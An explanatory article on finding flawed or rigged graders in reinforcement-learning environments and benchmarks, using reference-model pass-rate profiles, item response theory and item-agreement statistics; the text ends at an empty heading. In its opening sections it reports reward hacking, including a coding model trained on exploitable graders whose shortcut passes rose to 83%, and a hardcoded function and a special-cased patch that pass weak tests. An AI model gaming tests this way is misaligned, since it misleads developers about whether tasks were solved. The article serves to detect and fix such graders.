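# Using Reference Models' Pass Rates to Find Flawed or Rigged Graders

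## Graders, reference models and the expected order of pass rates

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by having it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and changing the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers use it to teach language models programming, mathematics and office work. People cannot mark millions of attempts by hand, so the score usually comes from a grader, which is a program or a second model that decides whether an attempt passes. An environment consists of the task, the setting in which the model acts, and the grader.

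Graders contain mistakes, and a model in training learns from them. One way to look for these mistakes is to run several models of known strength on the same task and compare their pass rates. On a sound task, stronger models should usually pass more often. A task deserves a closer look if it breaks this order or if far more models pass it than its difficulty would suggest.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

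Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the start-ups that build environments. In the process they describe, the model receives a written task and a set of permitted actions, such as running code or clicking buttons. The grader scores the model's attempt, often by running unit tests, which are short programs that call the new code and compare its output with the expected output. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the successful strategy more likely.

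Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, compares attempts at the same task. Each attempt receives the value (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards for that task. Suppose a model tries a task eight times and the grader gives two attempts a reward of 1 for passing and the other six a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training pushes the model towards the passing attempts and away from the failing ones. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

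This arithmetic uses only the grader's verdict. If one of the two passing attempts repaired the program and the other exploited a flaw in the tests, both get +1.73. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding model on software tasks with exploitable graders, then tested it on 120 tasks it had not seen. The share of attempts that passed through a shortcut rose from 0% to 83%, while the share that actually solved the task rose only from 9.1% to 9.5%. When the researchers repaired the graders during training, shortcuts stayed at 0% and actual solutions reached 19.7%. The researchers had first trained the model on 11,000 examples, 3,000 of which showed cheating, so the experiment is better evidence of how training amplifies a shortcut than of how quickly a model would find one unaided.

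Environments often have faults even when developers look for them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that developers audited its environments before training and still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run, some to graders and some to the surrounding software. One researcher described the standard for graders to Barber and Denain: "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked."

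### Wrong acceptance and wrong rejection

A wrong acceptance happens when the grader passes work that does not do the task. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the number of days in any month of any year, and the tests check only January 2023 and February 2023. This code passes:

```python
def days_in_month(month, year):
    if month == 2:
        return 28
    return 31
```

It gives the wrong answer for April, and for February in a leap year. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, by Auriel W, lists this among the recurring faults of environments for coding agents, and describes what the model learns from it: "Read the tests, hardcode the outputs, skip understanding the bug." Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found a similar real case in the data behind an open coding agent, where a patch made a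 special exception for the exact path that the test checked. The patch had passed the tests, so it went into the training set as an example of good work.

A wrong rejection is the opposite error, in which the grader fails work that does the task. The answer key may be wrong, or the tests may require something that the task never asked for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The task is to make a diagram tool read type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name. A correct solution that doesn't use the name fails with an import error.

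If every correct attempt at such a task fails, training on it wastes computing time. Training does more damage when a few attempts pass for an irrelevant reason, such as guessing the hidden name, because the algorithm then pushes the model away from the correct attempts that failed. One benchmark can contain both errors. Reviewers in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the harder benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, found overly strict tests on some tasks and tests that passed incomplete fixes on others.

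### The panel and four profiles

A reference model is a model of known strength that a developer runs on a task to test the task itself. Several reference models form a panel. NVIDIA's *Add a benchmark*, part of the documentation for its environment software, suggests a panel of five: the model the developer plans to train, GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5 Nano, and two versions of the open model Qwen 3. That list dates from February 2026 and much stronger models now exist, but knowing the models' order of strength matters more than using the latest ones.

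Each panel model attempts the task several times, and its pass rate is the share of those attempts that the grader passes. The task's pass-rate profile lists the pass rates of all the panel models, from weakest to strongest. Here are four invented profiles for five models with twenty attempts each.

| Profile | A (weakest) | B | C | D | E (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
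| Inverted | 75% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| All passing | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All failing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A sound task of medium difficulty should produce pass rates that rise with model strength. A loose grader can produce the same pattern, because a stronger model may be better both at the task and at finding the gap in the tests.

The inverted profile is the classic sign of a wrong answer key. If the key to a mathematics problem contains the result of a common mistake, weak models make the mistake and pass, while strong models avoid it and fail. An inversion can also occur even when the grader is sound. A strong model may use up its time limit checking its work, or the weaker model may have had special training on that kind of problem. Small inversions can also be due to chance. At a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error over twenty attempts is √(0.5 ×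 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, so a ten-point gap between two neighbouring models is little evidence of a real difference. The fall from 75% to 10% in the table is far too large to be explained by chance.

When every model passes a task, the task may be easy, the grader may accept almost anything, or the models may have seen the solution in their training data. OpenAI grew suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter that the description did not call for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning the software release that had introduced the parameter.

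When every reference model fails a task, the task may be hard or impossible. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. The other 40% or so were probably just hard. Developers who spoke to Barber and Denain would train on a task only if a model had solved it at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, or if a person had solved it without seeing the answer.

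Flat results are too common for each one to be treated as a warning sign. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) studied 45,769 programming tasks that a single strong open model had attempted about five times each. The model passed every attempt on 49.8% of the tasks, failed every attempt on 32.5%, and had mixed results on only 17.7%. A panel of models with a wide range of strengths would turn some of those flat results into rising profiles, but surely not all.

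### A formula from exam design

Item response theory (IRT) turns the expected order into numbers. It is a family of statistical models from educational testing that give the chance of passing an item, the field's word for a single question or task, as a function of the test taker's ability and the item's properties. The two-parameter version is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − b)))

The parameter b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a test taker has a 50% chance of passing. The parameter a is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and only the difference between them matters, so the zero point is arbitrary.

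Give the five models in the table abilities of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and take a task with a = 1 and b = 1. Three of the values are easy to work out by hand:

- Model A has ability −1. The exponent is −1 × (−1 − 1) = 2, exp(2) is about 7.39, and 1 / 8.39 gives 0.12.
- Model C has ability 1. The exponent is 0, exp(0) is 1, and 1 / 2 gives 0.50.
- Model D has ability 2. The exponent is −1 × (2 − 1) = −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 gives 0.73.

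Models B and E have expected pass rates of 27% and 88%, so the full expected profile is 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%, close to the rising row of the table. Every model would pass at least 95% of the time if b were −4, and none would pass more than 5% of the time if b were 6.

No value of b yields the inverted row as long as a is positive. That requires a negative a, a curve that falls as ability grows. An inversion thus conflicts with the expected order however hard the task is, whereas a row of passes is odd only if someone had good reason to expect a high b. (Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, use a four-parameter version, which adds a floor for lucky guesses and a ceiling below 100%.)

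The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a simpler version of this formula in 1960, in which all items share the same slope, and the statistician Allan Birnbaum gave each item its own. In 1948, the psychologist Jane Loevinger had already proposed a measure of how well the results on one item agree with the results on the others. Rob Mokken, a Dutch political scientist, built on her measure in 1971 with a method that assumes no particular curve, only that the chance of passing never falls as ability rises. Teachers use the same basic idea when they check the answer key because good students missed a question and poor ones got it right. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, flagging a question for expert review when, for example, the models that answer it correctly tend to have low total scores.

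Exams have an advantage over panels because thousands of students each answer once, while a panel has only a few models that each try many times. More attempts make each model's pass rate more precise but do not add models, and five models give very few points from which to estimate a slope.

### Where the expected difficulty comes from

To judge whether too many models pass a task, a developer needs an estimate of its difficulty that doesn't come from the suspect pass rates. Human ratings are one source, and Rajan uses them to compare programming tasks only with others of the same rated difficulty, but they can be a poor guide to what models find hard. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of models on six sets of questions. It compared these estimates with measures such as school grade,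 expert ratings and question length, most of which had little or no positive correlation with them. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated fairly well with difficulty in one set of mathematics problems (0.49) but not in another (−0.08).

People and models agree somewhat better on the Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), where models generally did better on puzzles that people also solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people missed in all three human judgments. An auditor who used human difficulty to predict model pass rates would have suspected leaked answers or a loose grader. The researchers inspected these cases by hand, could not identify a single cause, and thought the model was simply better at finding and weighing candidate answers.

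The time a person needs to complete a task is a more concrete measure of difficulty. *BRIDGE* (2026) finds that difficulty from the two-parameter formula rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time, so each doubling of the time adds about the same amount of difficulty. That result comes from task collections with known human times from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Most tasks have no such record. *BRIDGE* estimates the missing times from model results, which is useful for forecasting but circular for an audit, because a loose grader makes the task look easy and so makes the estimated time too short.

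For code repairs, a developer can estimate difficulty from the reference solution, the fix that the project adopted. Al-Haque and Johnson predicted a model's success from features of that fix, the repository and the task description, and found that difficulty depended largely on how scattered the fix was and how large the repository was. Their predictions ranked a task the model had solved above one it had not about 86% of the time. This is a good result for a whole collection of tasks, but it leaves roughly one such pair in seven in the wrong order, and it comes from a single model.

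Results on similar tasks are the remaining source of expectations. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) combines them with a task's text and tests to predict its difficulty before any model has run it. Such predictions are limited by the models and graders that produced the results. For example, the difficulty scores in *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark for finding software bugs, come from just three models, all from Anthropic, and its developers plan to recompute them with a wider panel. If the graders on the similar tasks share a fault, the predictions include its effect, and a new task with the same fault looks normal.

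Truong and colleagues argue that comparing results across many models reliably finds bad questions, and report that up to 84% of the questions they flagged had evident flaws. NVIDIA treats running a handful of models as a cheap first test for software bugs, and tells developers to read individual attempts afterwards. Rajan argues that pass rates cannot establish a flaw on their own, and that an auditor has to run a wrong solution through the grader to see whether it passes.

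## The view that bad items break the ranking of models

Truong and colleagues trust pass rates more than NVIDIA or Rajan do. They start from the assumption behind almost every AI leaderboard, that a model's total score sums up its ability. If that is true, the results on sound items should agree with one another, and an auditor can find bad items by looking for those whose results disagree with the rest. The auditor needs only a table of which models passed which items, without any estimate of how hard each item is.

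One of the flawed questions they found shows how such a disagreement can arise. It comes from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. A car bought for $20,000 in 2007 "depreciates at a constant rate of 21% per year", and the question asks for its price in 2010. The answer in the key is $7,400, which comes from subtracting 21% of the original price, or $4,200, three times. Taking 21% off the car's remaining value each year gives about $9,861. A model that understands depreciation therefore scores lower on this question than one that makes the cruder calculation.

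### Why sound items should agree

Statisticians call a total score sufficient if someone who knows it learns nothing more about a model's ability from the details of which items the model passed. Suppose a weak model passes question 1 half the time and question 2 a quarter of the time, while a strong model passes them 75% and 50% of the time. Take only the cases in which a model passes exactly one of the two. The chance that it passed question 1 is:

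- Weak model: (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75
- Strong model: (0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.75

The two chances are equal, so knowing which question the model passed doesn't help us tell whether it is the weak or the strong one. Now we replace question 2 with one whose answer key is wrong, so that the weak model passes it half the time and the strong model only a quarter of the time. The chance that a model with one pass got it on question 1 becomes 0.5 for the weak model and 0.9 for the strong one. The total is still one, but which question the model passed now gives additional evidence about its ability.

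The sound pair works because the odds of passing question 1 are three times the odds of passing question 2 for both models (1 against 1/3, and 3 against 1). For the total to be sufficient, every pair of items must have a fixed ratio of this kind at every level of ability. In logarithms, the curves of any two items can then differ only by a constant, which gives

log(P(pass) / P(fail)) = ability − difficulty

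This is Rasch's model, the two-parameter formula with a = 1 for every item. The derivation also assumes that results on different items are independent for models of the same ability, so passing one item doesn't in itself make a model more likely to pass another.

It follows that the correlations are non-negative. For any two models, the stronger one is at least as likely to pass item i and at least as likely to pass item j, so the difference in their chances on item i times the difference on item j is never negative. The average of this product over all pairs of models is twice the covariance between the two items' results, so that covariance is also non-negative. An item's covariance with the total of the other items is the sum of its covariances with each of them, so it is non-negative too.

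These last steps assume only that every curve rises with ability. The rule therefore still holds when some items have steeper curves than others, even though the Rasch model that leads to it makes all curves equally steep. A clearly negative correlation means that at least one assumption has failed, but a positive one doesn't prove that an item is sound.

### Three measures of agreement

Truong and colleagues measure agreement in three ways. Each model has a single result per question, so the data consist of ones and zeros.

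The tetrachoric correlation treats each pass or fail as the outcome of a hidden continuous score. A model passes an item if its score is above a threshold, which is set to match the share of models that passed. The method assumes that the hidden scores on two items follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, and finds the correlation at which this distribution gives the observed share of models failing both. If half the models pass each item and a third fail both, the tetrachoric correlation is 0.5. If a quarter fail both, as expected when the results are unrelated, it is 0. An item's score is its average tetrachoric correlation with all the other items.

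The scalability coefficient is Loevinger's measure from 1948. For items i and j it is

H = (p_ij − p_i p_j) / min{p_i(1 − p_j), p_j(1 − p_i)}

where p_i and p_j are the shares of models that pass each item and p_ij is the share that pass both. The numerator is the covariance, and the denominator is the largest covariance that two items of those difficulties can have. Suppose 80% of models pass an easy item and 50% pass a hard one. If every model that passes the hard item also passes the easy one, the numerator is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, the denominator is also 0.1, and H is 1. An ordinary correlation would be only 0.5 for the same results, because the two items differ in difficulty. H avoids penalising an item just for being easier or harder than its neighbours.

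The item–total correlation is the simplest of the three. It compares the results on one item with the models' total scores.

### A worked example with six models

In a small example, a model's strength rank can stand in for its total score. Suppose six models are ranked from 1 (weakest) to 6 (strongest) and only the three strongest pass a task, so the results are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The average result is 0.5 and the average rank is 3.5. Multiplying each model's two deviations from these averages and adding the products gives 4.5. The squared deviations add up to 1.5 for the results and 17.5 for the ranks, so the correlation is 4.5 / √(1.5 × 17.5) = 0.88.

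| Results, weakest to strongest | Correlation with rank |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | +0.88 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.88 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | −0.65 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | undefined |

The last row matters most for finding loose graders. When all six models pass, the results do not vary, and the formula divides zero by zero. The tetrachoric correlation and H are undefined for the same reason. None of these measures can therefore detect a grader that passes everything or one that fails everything.

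Six models are also too few to rule out chance. If three of the six pass at random, there are 20 equally likely outcomes, and one of them is the fully reversed row. Among 1,000 such items, about 50 would show a correlation of −0.88. The third row is even less alarming, since a single random failure falls on the strongest model one time in six. The correlation between rank and unrelated results has a standard deviation of 1 / √(n − 1) for n models, which is 0.45 for six models and 0.11 for eighty.

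### What experts found among the flagged questions

Truong and colleagues first tested their measures on GSM8K, where an earlier manual revision had identified 88 of 997 questions as ambiguous or having the wrong answer key. They took the results of 90 models from HELM, a public leaderboard, ranked the questions from most to least suspicious, and counted how many of the 88 a reviewer would find while working down the list. According to Stanford AI Lab, all three measures beat two simpler baselines, one of which looked only at how divided the models were on each question. No measure found all the bad questions, and the three flagged partly different sets. Each measure found most of its bad questions early in the list.

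In the second test, which had no known answers, the researchers used the tetrachoric correlation to pick the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. They gave these to reviewers, including two licensed medical professionals, a native Thai speaker and a psychologist specialising in mathematics assessment. The table lists the size of each benchmark and some of the flaws the reviewers found. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and AIR-Bench tests whether models respond safely to harmful requests.

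| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Share reviewed | Typical flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90 | 997 | 5% | Correct answers rejected for their format; percentage changes treated as fixed amounts |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 79 | 271 | 18% | Several options correct |
| AIR-Bench | 41 | 5,693 | 1% | Slang that obscures the request; uneven grading |
| ThaiExam | 40 | 560 | 9% | Scanning errors; answers that depend on cultural norms |
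| MedQA | 91 | 998 | 5% | Missing clinical details |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 79 | 252 | 20% | Rankings that change with place and year |
| MMLU professional medicine | 79 | 261 | 19% | Missing photographs; contradictory symptoms |
| OpenBookQA | 91 | 500 | 10% | Wrong answer keys |
| MMLU, five other subjects | 79 | 565 | 9% | References to earlier questions that are not shown |

Reviewers confirmed 42 of the 50 flags, or 84%, on the benchmark with the best result. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes this as the precision "across nine popular AI benchmarks", but it is the highest of the nine figures, not their average. The nine figures are also hard to compare. Fifty questions are a fifth of the clinical knowledge set, so reviewers had to include much less extreme questions there, whereas in AIR-Bench they saw only the most extreme 1%.

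Some of the confirmed flaws are the kind the theory predicts. The answer key for one MMLU econometrics question says that a parsimonious model "includes too many variables", the opposite of what the word means. An AIR-Bench prompt asks for a story about a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", using "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about an actual bird did better on this test of stereotyping than models that understood it. On another AIR-Bench question, any answer that mentioned consulting a professional passed, whatever else it contained. The correlations could detect this wrong acceptance because only some models add such advice.

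Grading faults were far more common than wrong keys in the one sample with a full breakdown. Human reviewers checked the first 100 GSM8K questions and judged about 30 invalid. About 28 of these (93.3%) had grading faults, one was ambiguous, and one had a wrong key. The grader required the last number in a response to match the key exactly, so it rejected "15.0" when the key was "15". In a question about popsicles and ice cream, it accepted $7 but rejected $7.00, even though the question gave prices to two decimal places.

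This sample also provides a base rate for judging the 84%. The reviewers did not choose the first 100 questions for being suspicious, so a random batch of 50 from GSM8K should contain about 15 invalid ones by the same broad standard. A precision of 84% on such a benchmark would be a little under three times better than picking at random. The improvement looks larger when measured against the 88 known bad questions, since a random 50 would include only four or five of them, but those 88 exclude grading faults. A threefold gain is still valuable to a developer with limited money for expert review. The flags also led the GSM8K reviewer to 16 invalid questions that the earlier revision had missed.

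### How large a panel the method needs

Truong and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with different numbers of models. The share of the top 50 flags that proved correct rose as they added models, and it varied less from one random selection of models to the next. It also rose when the models came from more organisations and included larger and newer ones. They recommend using a panel of 60 to 80 models, including large ones, from at least ten organisations, and updating it every quarter.

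The advice about organisations reflects how similar language models are, since many share training data and architecture. Ten models from one developer may all make the same mistake on a question, so treating their results as independent overstates the evidence.

Using 80 models does not necessarily take more computing than using a small panel. One attempt by each of 80 models is fewer runs than the 100 in the earlier example, in which five models made twenty attempts each. The difficulty for training environments is finding 80 models that can do the task at all. The data released with Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* covers 180 models, and the highest-scoring one is an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of these models would fail every long programming task in a current training set, and their rows of zeros would add nothing to a correlation. A panel of only the newest models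 would pass nearly every GSM8K question, which would also leave little variation. The method works best with a panel of widely varying ability and tasks of middling difficulty for that panel.

### A measure without a fixed curve

The tetrachoric correlation relies on a normal distribution that nobody observes, and an ordinary correlation measures only how well a straight line fits. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, propose a measure that assumes only that better results on one sound item go with better results on another. They call it the signed isotonic R². (Hardy and Domingue were also among the co-authors of *Fantastic Bugs*.)

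For two items i and j, the method finds the function f that best predicts the results on j from the results on i, among all functions that never fall. It then calculates

R² = 1 − Σ(y_j − f(y_i))² / Σ(y_j − mean of y_j)²

where the sums run over the models. R² is the share of the variation in item j that the function explains. A falling relationship needs separate treatment, because the best function that never falls is then flat and explains nothing. The full definition therefore also fits a function that never rises, keeps whichever of the two fits better, and gives R² a minus sign if the falling one wins. An item's final score is the average of its signed values with all the other items, and reviewers start with the lowest.

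This flexibility can improve the fit to pass rates from repeated attempts. Suppose five models have pass rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% on one task and, in the same order, 10%, 30%, 20%, 60% and 90% on another. The second set falls only once, from 30% to 20%, and the best-fitting non-falling function replaces both values with their average, 25%. Its squared errors add up to 50, compared with a total variation of 4,280, so its R² is 0.99, compared with 0.82 for a straight line.

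This flexibility lets the function fit noise in small panels. If the second task's pass rates were normally distributed random noise, the best-fitting non-decreasing function would still explain an average of 32% of their variation with five models, and 5% with eighty. A developer with a small panel could easily mistake this fit for agreement between tasks.

The measure loses its flexibility when each result is a single pass or fail, because the first item then has only two possible values and a straight line can fit any function of two points. Hardy and colleagues note in their appendix that the measure then reduces to the square of the ordinary correlation, with the original sign restored. A correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.25 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.01, so strong relationships count for more in the average. All the AI results in their main comparison are single passes or fails, so any advantage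 over the ordinary correlation there comes from the squaring.

They score each measure by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad item ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

| Dataset | Signed isotonic R² | Ordinary correlation | Tetrachoric correlation | Item–total correlation (item left out of total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
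| MMLU high-school mathematics | 0.908 | 0.889 | 0.765 | 0.789 |
| GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.870 |
| MMLU, five subjects | 0.861 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.871 |
| School science pilot (human) | 0.983 | 0.917 | 0.896 | 0.896 |

The fifth dataset is a 31-item test taken by 7,780 people. It has one bad item, which all four measures ranked first. The four measures are practically tied on GSM8K and the five MMLU subjects. The new measure clearly beats the tetrachoric correlation in high-school mathematics and beats the other three measures in the science pilot. But the pilot had only 20 items, which gives at most 100 pairs of a good and a bad item to compare, so the gap between 0.983 and 0.917 is at most seven pairs.

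Even with an AUC of 0.87, reviewers would have to check many sound questions to find all the bad ones. GSM8K has roughly 900 sound questions, so an average of about 115 would rank above each bad one. Reviewers can quickly find the bad questions near the top of the list, but the rest are scattered among sound ones.

The labels may also favour measures of this type. For the AI benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues combined the flaws found in the earlier manual revision with those that Truong and colleagues had confirmed. Reviewers found the second set by checking questions that the tetrachoric correlation had flagged. Flawed questions with normal correlations were therefore less likely to be labelled as flawed, so the true AUC could be lower.

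To test the measure with fewer test takers, they drew 20 random samples of 50 models and 200 questions from each AI benchmark. Signed isotonic R² had the best average rank among more than a hundred statistics, narrowly ahead of one based on tetrachoric correlations. In a further experiment with 5,600 samples, they varied the number of questions from 8 to 512 and used as few as 40% of the original models. The measure was again the most reliable of those that compare items in pairs. But 40% of these panels is still more than 30 models, and neither experiment shows that the method would work with five or six.

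The new measure is also fast to compute. Computing it for GSM8K together with nearly all the other pairwise statistics took 22 seconds, while the tetrachoric correlations alone took just over three minutes. Both times are negligible compared with the time it takes to run the models, so speed matters mainly for collections with many thousands of items.

### When the total score misleads

The argument assumes that a single ability raises the chance of passing every item. Suppose instead that mathematics questions depend on one ability and law questions on another. The correlation between a mathematics question and a law question then depends on how the two abilities are correlated across the models in the panel. Sound questions still correlate positively if models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at law, but sound questions from the two subjects can correlate negatively if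 models that are better at one subject tend to be worse at the other.

If two specialised models pass only the mathematics question and two pass only the law question, the questions have a correlation of −1, although neither is flawed. Adding four weak models that fail both questions and four strong ones that pass both raises the correlation to +0.33, because the differences in general strength now outweigh the specialisation. False alarms of this type are therefore less likely with models that vary widely in general strength than with similarly strong specialists. If most of the questions in the collection were about mathematics, a panel of such specialists would make the sound law questions look flawed.

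Hardy and colleagues expect language models' results to depend mainly on a single ability, because the models all begin by learning to predict internet text. The measure did nearly as well on the five mixed MMLU subjects, which range from abstract algebra to US foreign policy, as it did on GSM8K. This is encouraging, but it shows only that those subjects were similar enough for the method to work on results from 79 models. For collections that clearly test several abilities, Hardy and colleagues advise analysing each topic separately. A developer who trains on programming, spreadsheets and web browsing would probably need to do the same, leaving fewer tasks to compare in each group. Even within one topic, a sound task can occasionally favour a weaker model.

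The total score can also mislead when too many of its items are bad. Suppose all items are equally good at separating models, but a share s of them are reversed. A sound item then agrees with the other sound items and disagrees with the reversed ones, so its average correlation with the other items is proportional to 1 − 2s. A reversed item's average has the same size but the opposite sign. With 10% of items reversed, the two groups remain far apart. At 50%, both averages are zero, and above 50%, the sound items are flagged instead of the reversed ones.

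An earlier draft by Truong and colleagues contains a simulation close to the 50% case. They generated results for 100 models on 200 questions and drew each question's discrimination at random between −1 and 1, so about half the questions favoured weaker models. The correlation measures did no better than random guessing at finding these questions, while the discrimination estimated from a fitted two-parameter curve did well. Public benchmarks are unlikely to have half their items reversed, but a newly built set of training environments might come closer if a mistake in a shared grader affects many tasks.

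GSM8K may offer a milder real example of a shared fault. Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards. A grader that rejects a certain way of writing numbers repeatedly penalises the same models. Results on the affected questions then agree with one another, and they lower the total scores against which every question is judged. To find such faults, the researchers gave OpenAI's o1 each question, its key and several graded responses from other models, and asked it to look for correct answers that the grader had rejected, ambiguous wording and wrong keys. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, 98% of those o1 flagged as invalid were invalid.

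## Response curves that fall as models get stronger

A low pass rate can mean that a question is hard or that its answer key is wrong. The correlations that Truong and colleagues compute help separate the two cases, but they give only one number per question. A fitted curve also shows the ability levels at which models fail. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) fit two curves to each question, one that rises with ability and one that falls, and flag the questions that the falling curve fits better.

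### The floor and the ceiling

They use the four-parameter version of the formula from exam design:

P(pass) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − b)))

As before, a is the discrimination and b is the difficulty. The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model passes, which is about 25% if it guesses among four options. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model passes. On a sound item, d should be close to 1, or slightly lower if strong models sometimes make careless mistakes.

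If the key is wrong, strong models avoid the keyed answer and d drops towards 0. The ceiling d then lies below the floor c, so the curve falls as ability grows even though a is positive. The table gives the chance of passing three invented four-option questions, each with a = 1 and c = 0.25, for the five models from the earlier example, whose abilities range from −1 to 3.

| Question | A (weakest) | B | C | D | E (strongest) |
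|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (b = 1, d = 1) | 34% | 45% | 63% | 80% | 91% |
| Hard (b = 3, d = 1) | 26% | 29% | 34% | 45% | 63% |
| Wrong key (b = 1, d = 0) | 22% | 18% | 13% | 7% | 3% |

Nearly all the evidence for telling the hard question from the wrongly keyed one comes from the strong models. Model A has almost the same chance of passing either, so its result hardly helps. Model E passes the hard question 63% of the time and the wrongly keyed one 3% of the time.

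The curve in the last row falls only because weak models sometimes guess the wrong answer that is in the key. A programming task has no options to guess from, so if its tests require a function name that the description never mentions, weak and strong models all fail and the curve is flat at zero. The curve falls only if weak models have some way to pass, such as making a common mistake that is also in the answer key.

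### Problems with an ordinary fit

Researchers had looked for falling curves before, mostly by letting the discrimination a go negative. *β³-IRT* (2019) applied the idea to simple machine-learning classifiers and found that most items with negative discrimination had wrong labels. With clean labels, no item had negative discrimination. But the method worked only if very few of the items used for fitting had wrong labels. *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, 2021) fitted curves to the results of 161 question-answering systems on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. It allowed negative discrimination and added a ceiling, called feasibility, for questions that no system could be expected to get right.

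The sign of the discrimination is hard to estimate. *β⁴-IRT* (2023) recovered signs better than its 2019 predecessor, and points out that a fit with the wrong signs is of little use for finding wrong labels. The ceiling seems steadier. When Zhou and colleagues re-estimated their four-parameter model on random subsets of their items, the new ceilings correlated with the originals at 0.90 to 0.94, while the discriminations correlated at only 0.74 to 0.82.

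Fitted curves also share a weakness with total scores, because wrong keys distort the estimates of ability against which every item is judged.

### The forced-ceiling test

Land and Bikel deal with this in two stages. They first estimate abilities from well-behaved items only. An item qualifies if its results correlate above 0.2 with the models' accuracy on the other items in the same subset of a benchmark. For this fit they set c to the chance of a lucky guess and d to 1, and use one discrimination parameter for each subset. The filter keeps 16,300 items and removes 2,864. Only about 30% of the removed items later turn out to have falling curves, but the filter catches 97% of all items with falling curves, so very few are left to distort the ability estimates.

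In the second stage they hold the abilities fixed, return to the full set of 19,164 items and fit each one twice, once with d forced to 1 and once with d forced to 0. The other three parameters are free both times. The score is

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood. To compute it, take the probability that the fitted curve gives to each model's actual result, take the logarithm, and average over the models. A positive Δℓ means that the falling curve explains the results better.

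The values below illustrate this with six models, ranked from weakest to strongest, and assume that the models' abilities are evenly spaced.

| Results, weakest to strongest | Best rising curve | Best falling curve | Δℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.45 | 0.00 | +0.45 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.69 | 0.00 | +0.69 |
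| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the fourth row, a steep falling curve gives every result a probability close to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. A rising curve fits these results best when it is flat at 50%, and the logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69. The second and third rows both have a pass rate of one in six, but their scores are opposite because the only pass comes from the strongest model in one row and the weakest in the other. With only six models, one lucky guess is again enough to raise a false alarm.

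Forcing d to each extreme in turn works better than the simpler method of fitting each item once, with d free, and ranking the items by d. The free estimates pile up at the extremes. Of the 19,164 items, 12,357 have a ceiling above 0.999 and 151 have one below 0.001, so d barely helps a reviewer choose which of those 151 to read first. Forcing d also keeps the fitting algorithm from getting stuck far from the best solution, which can happen because it improves a starting guess step by step until no small change helps. With d free, the algorithm settled on an unremarkable ceiling of 0.73 for one wrongly keyed item, but it found the falling curve when the researchers started it from a falling curve.

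### Results from 114 models

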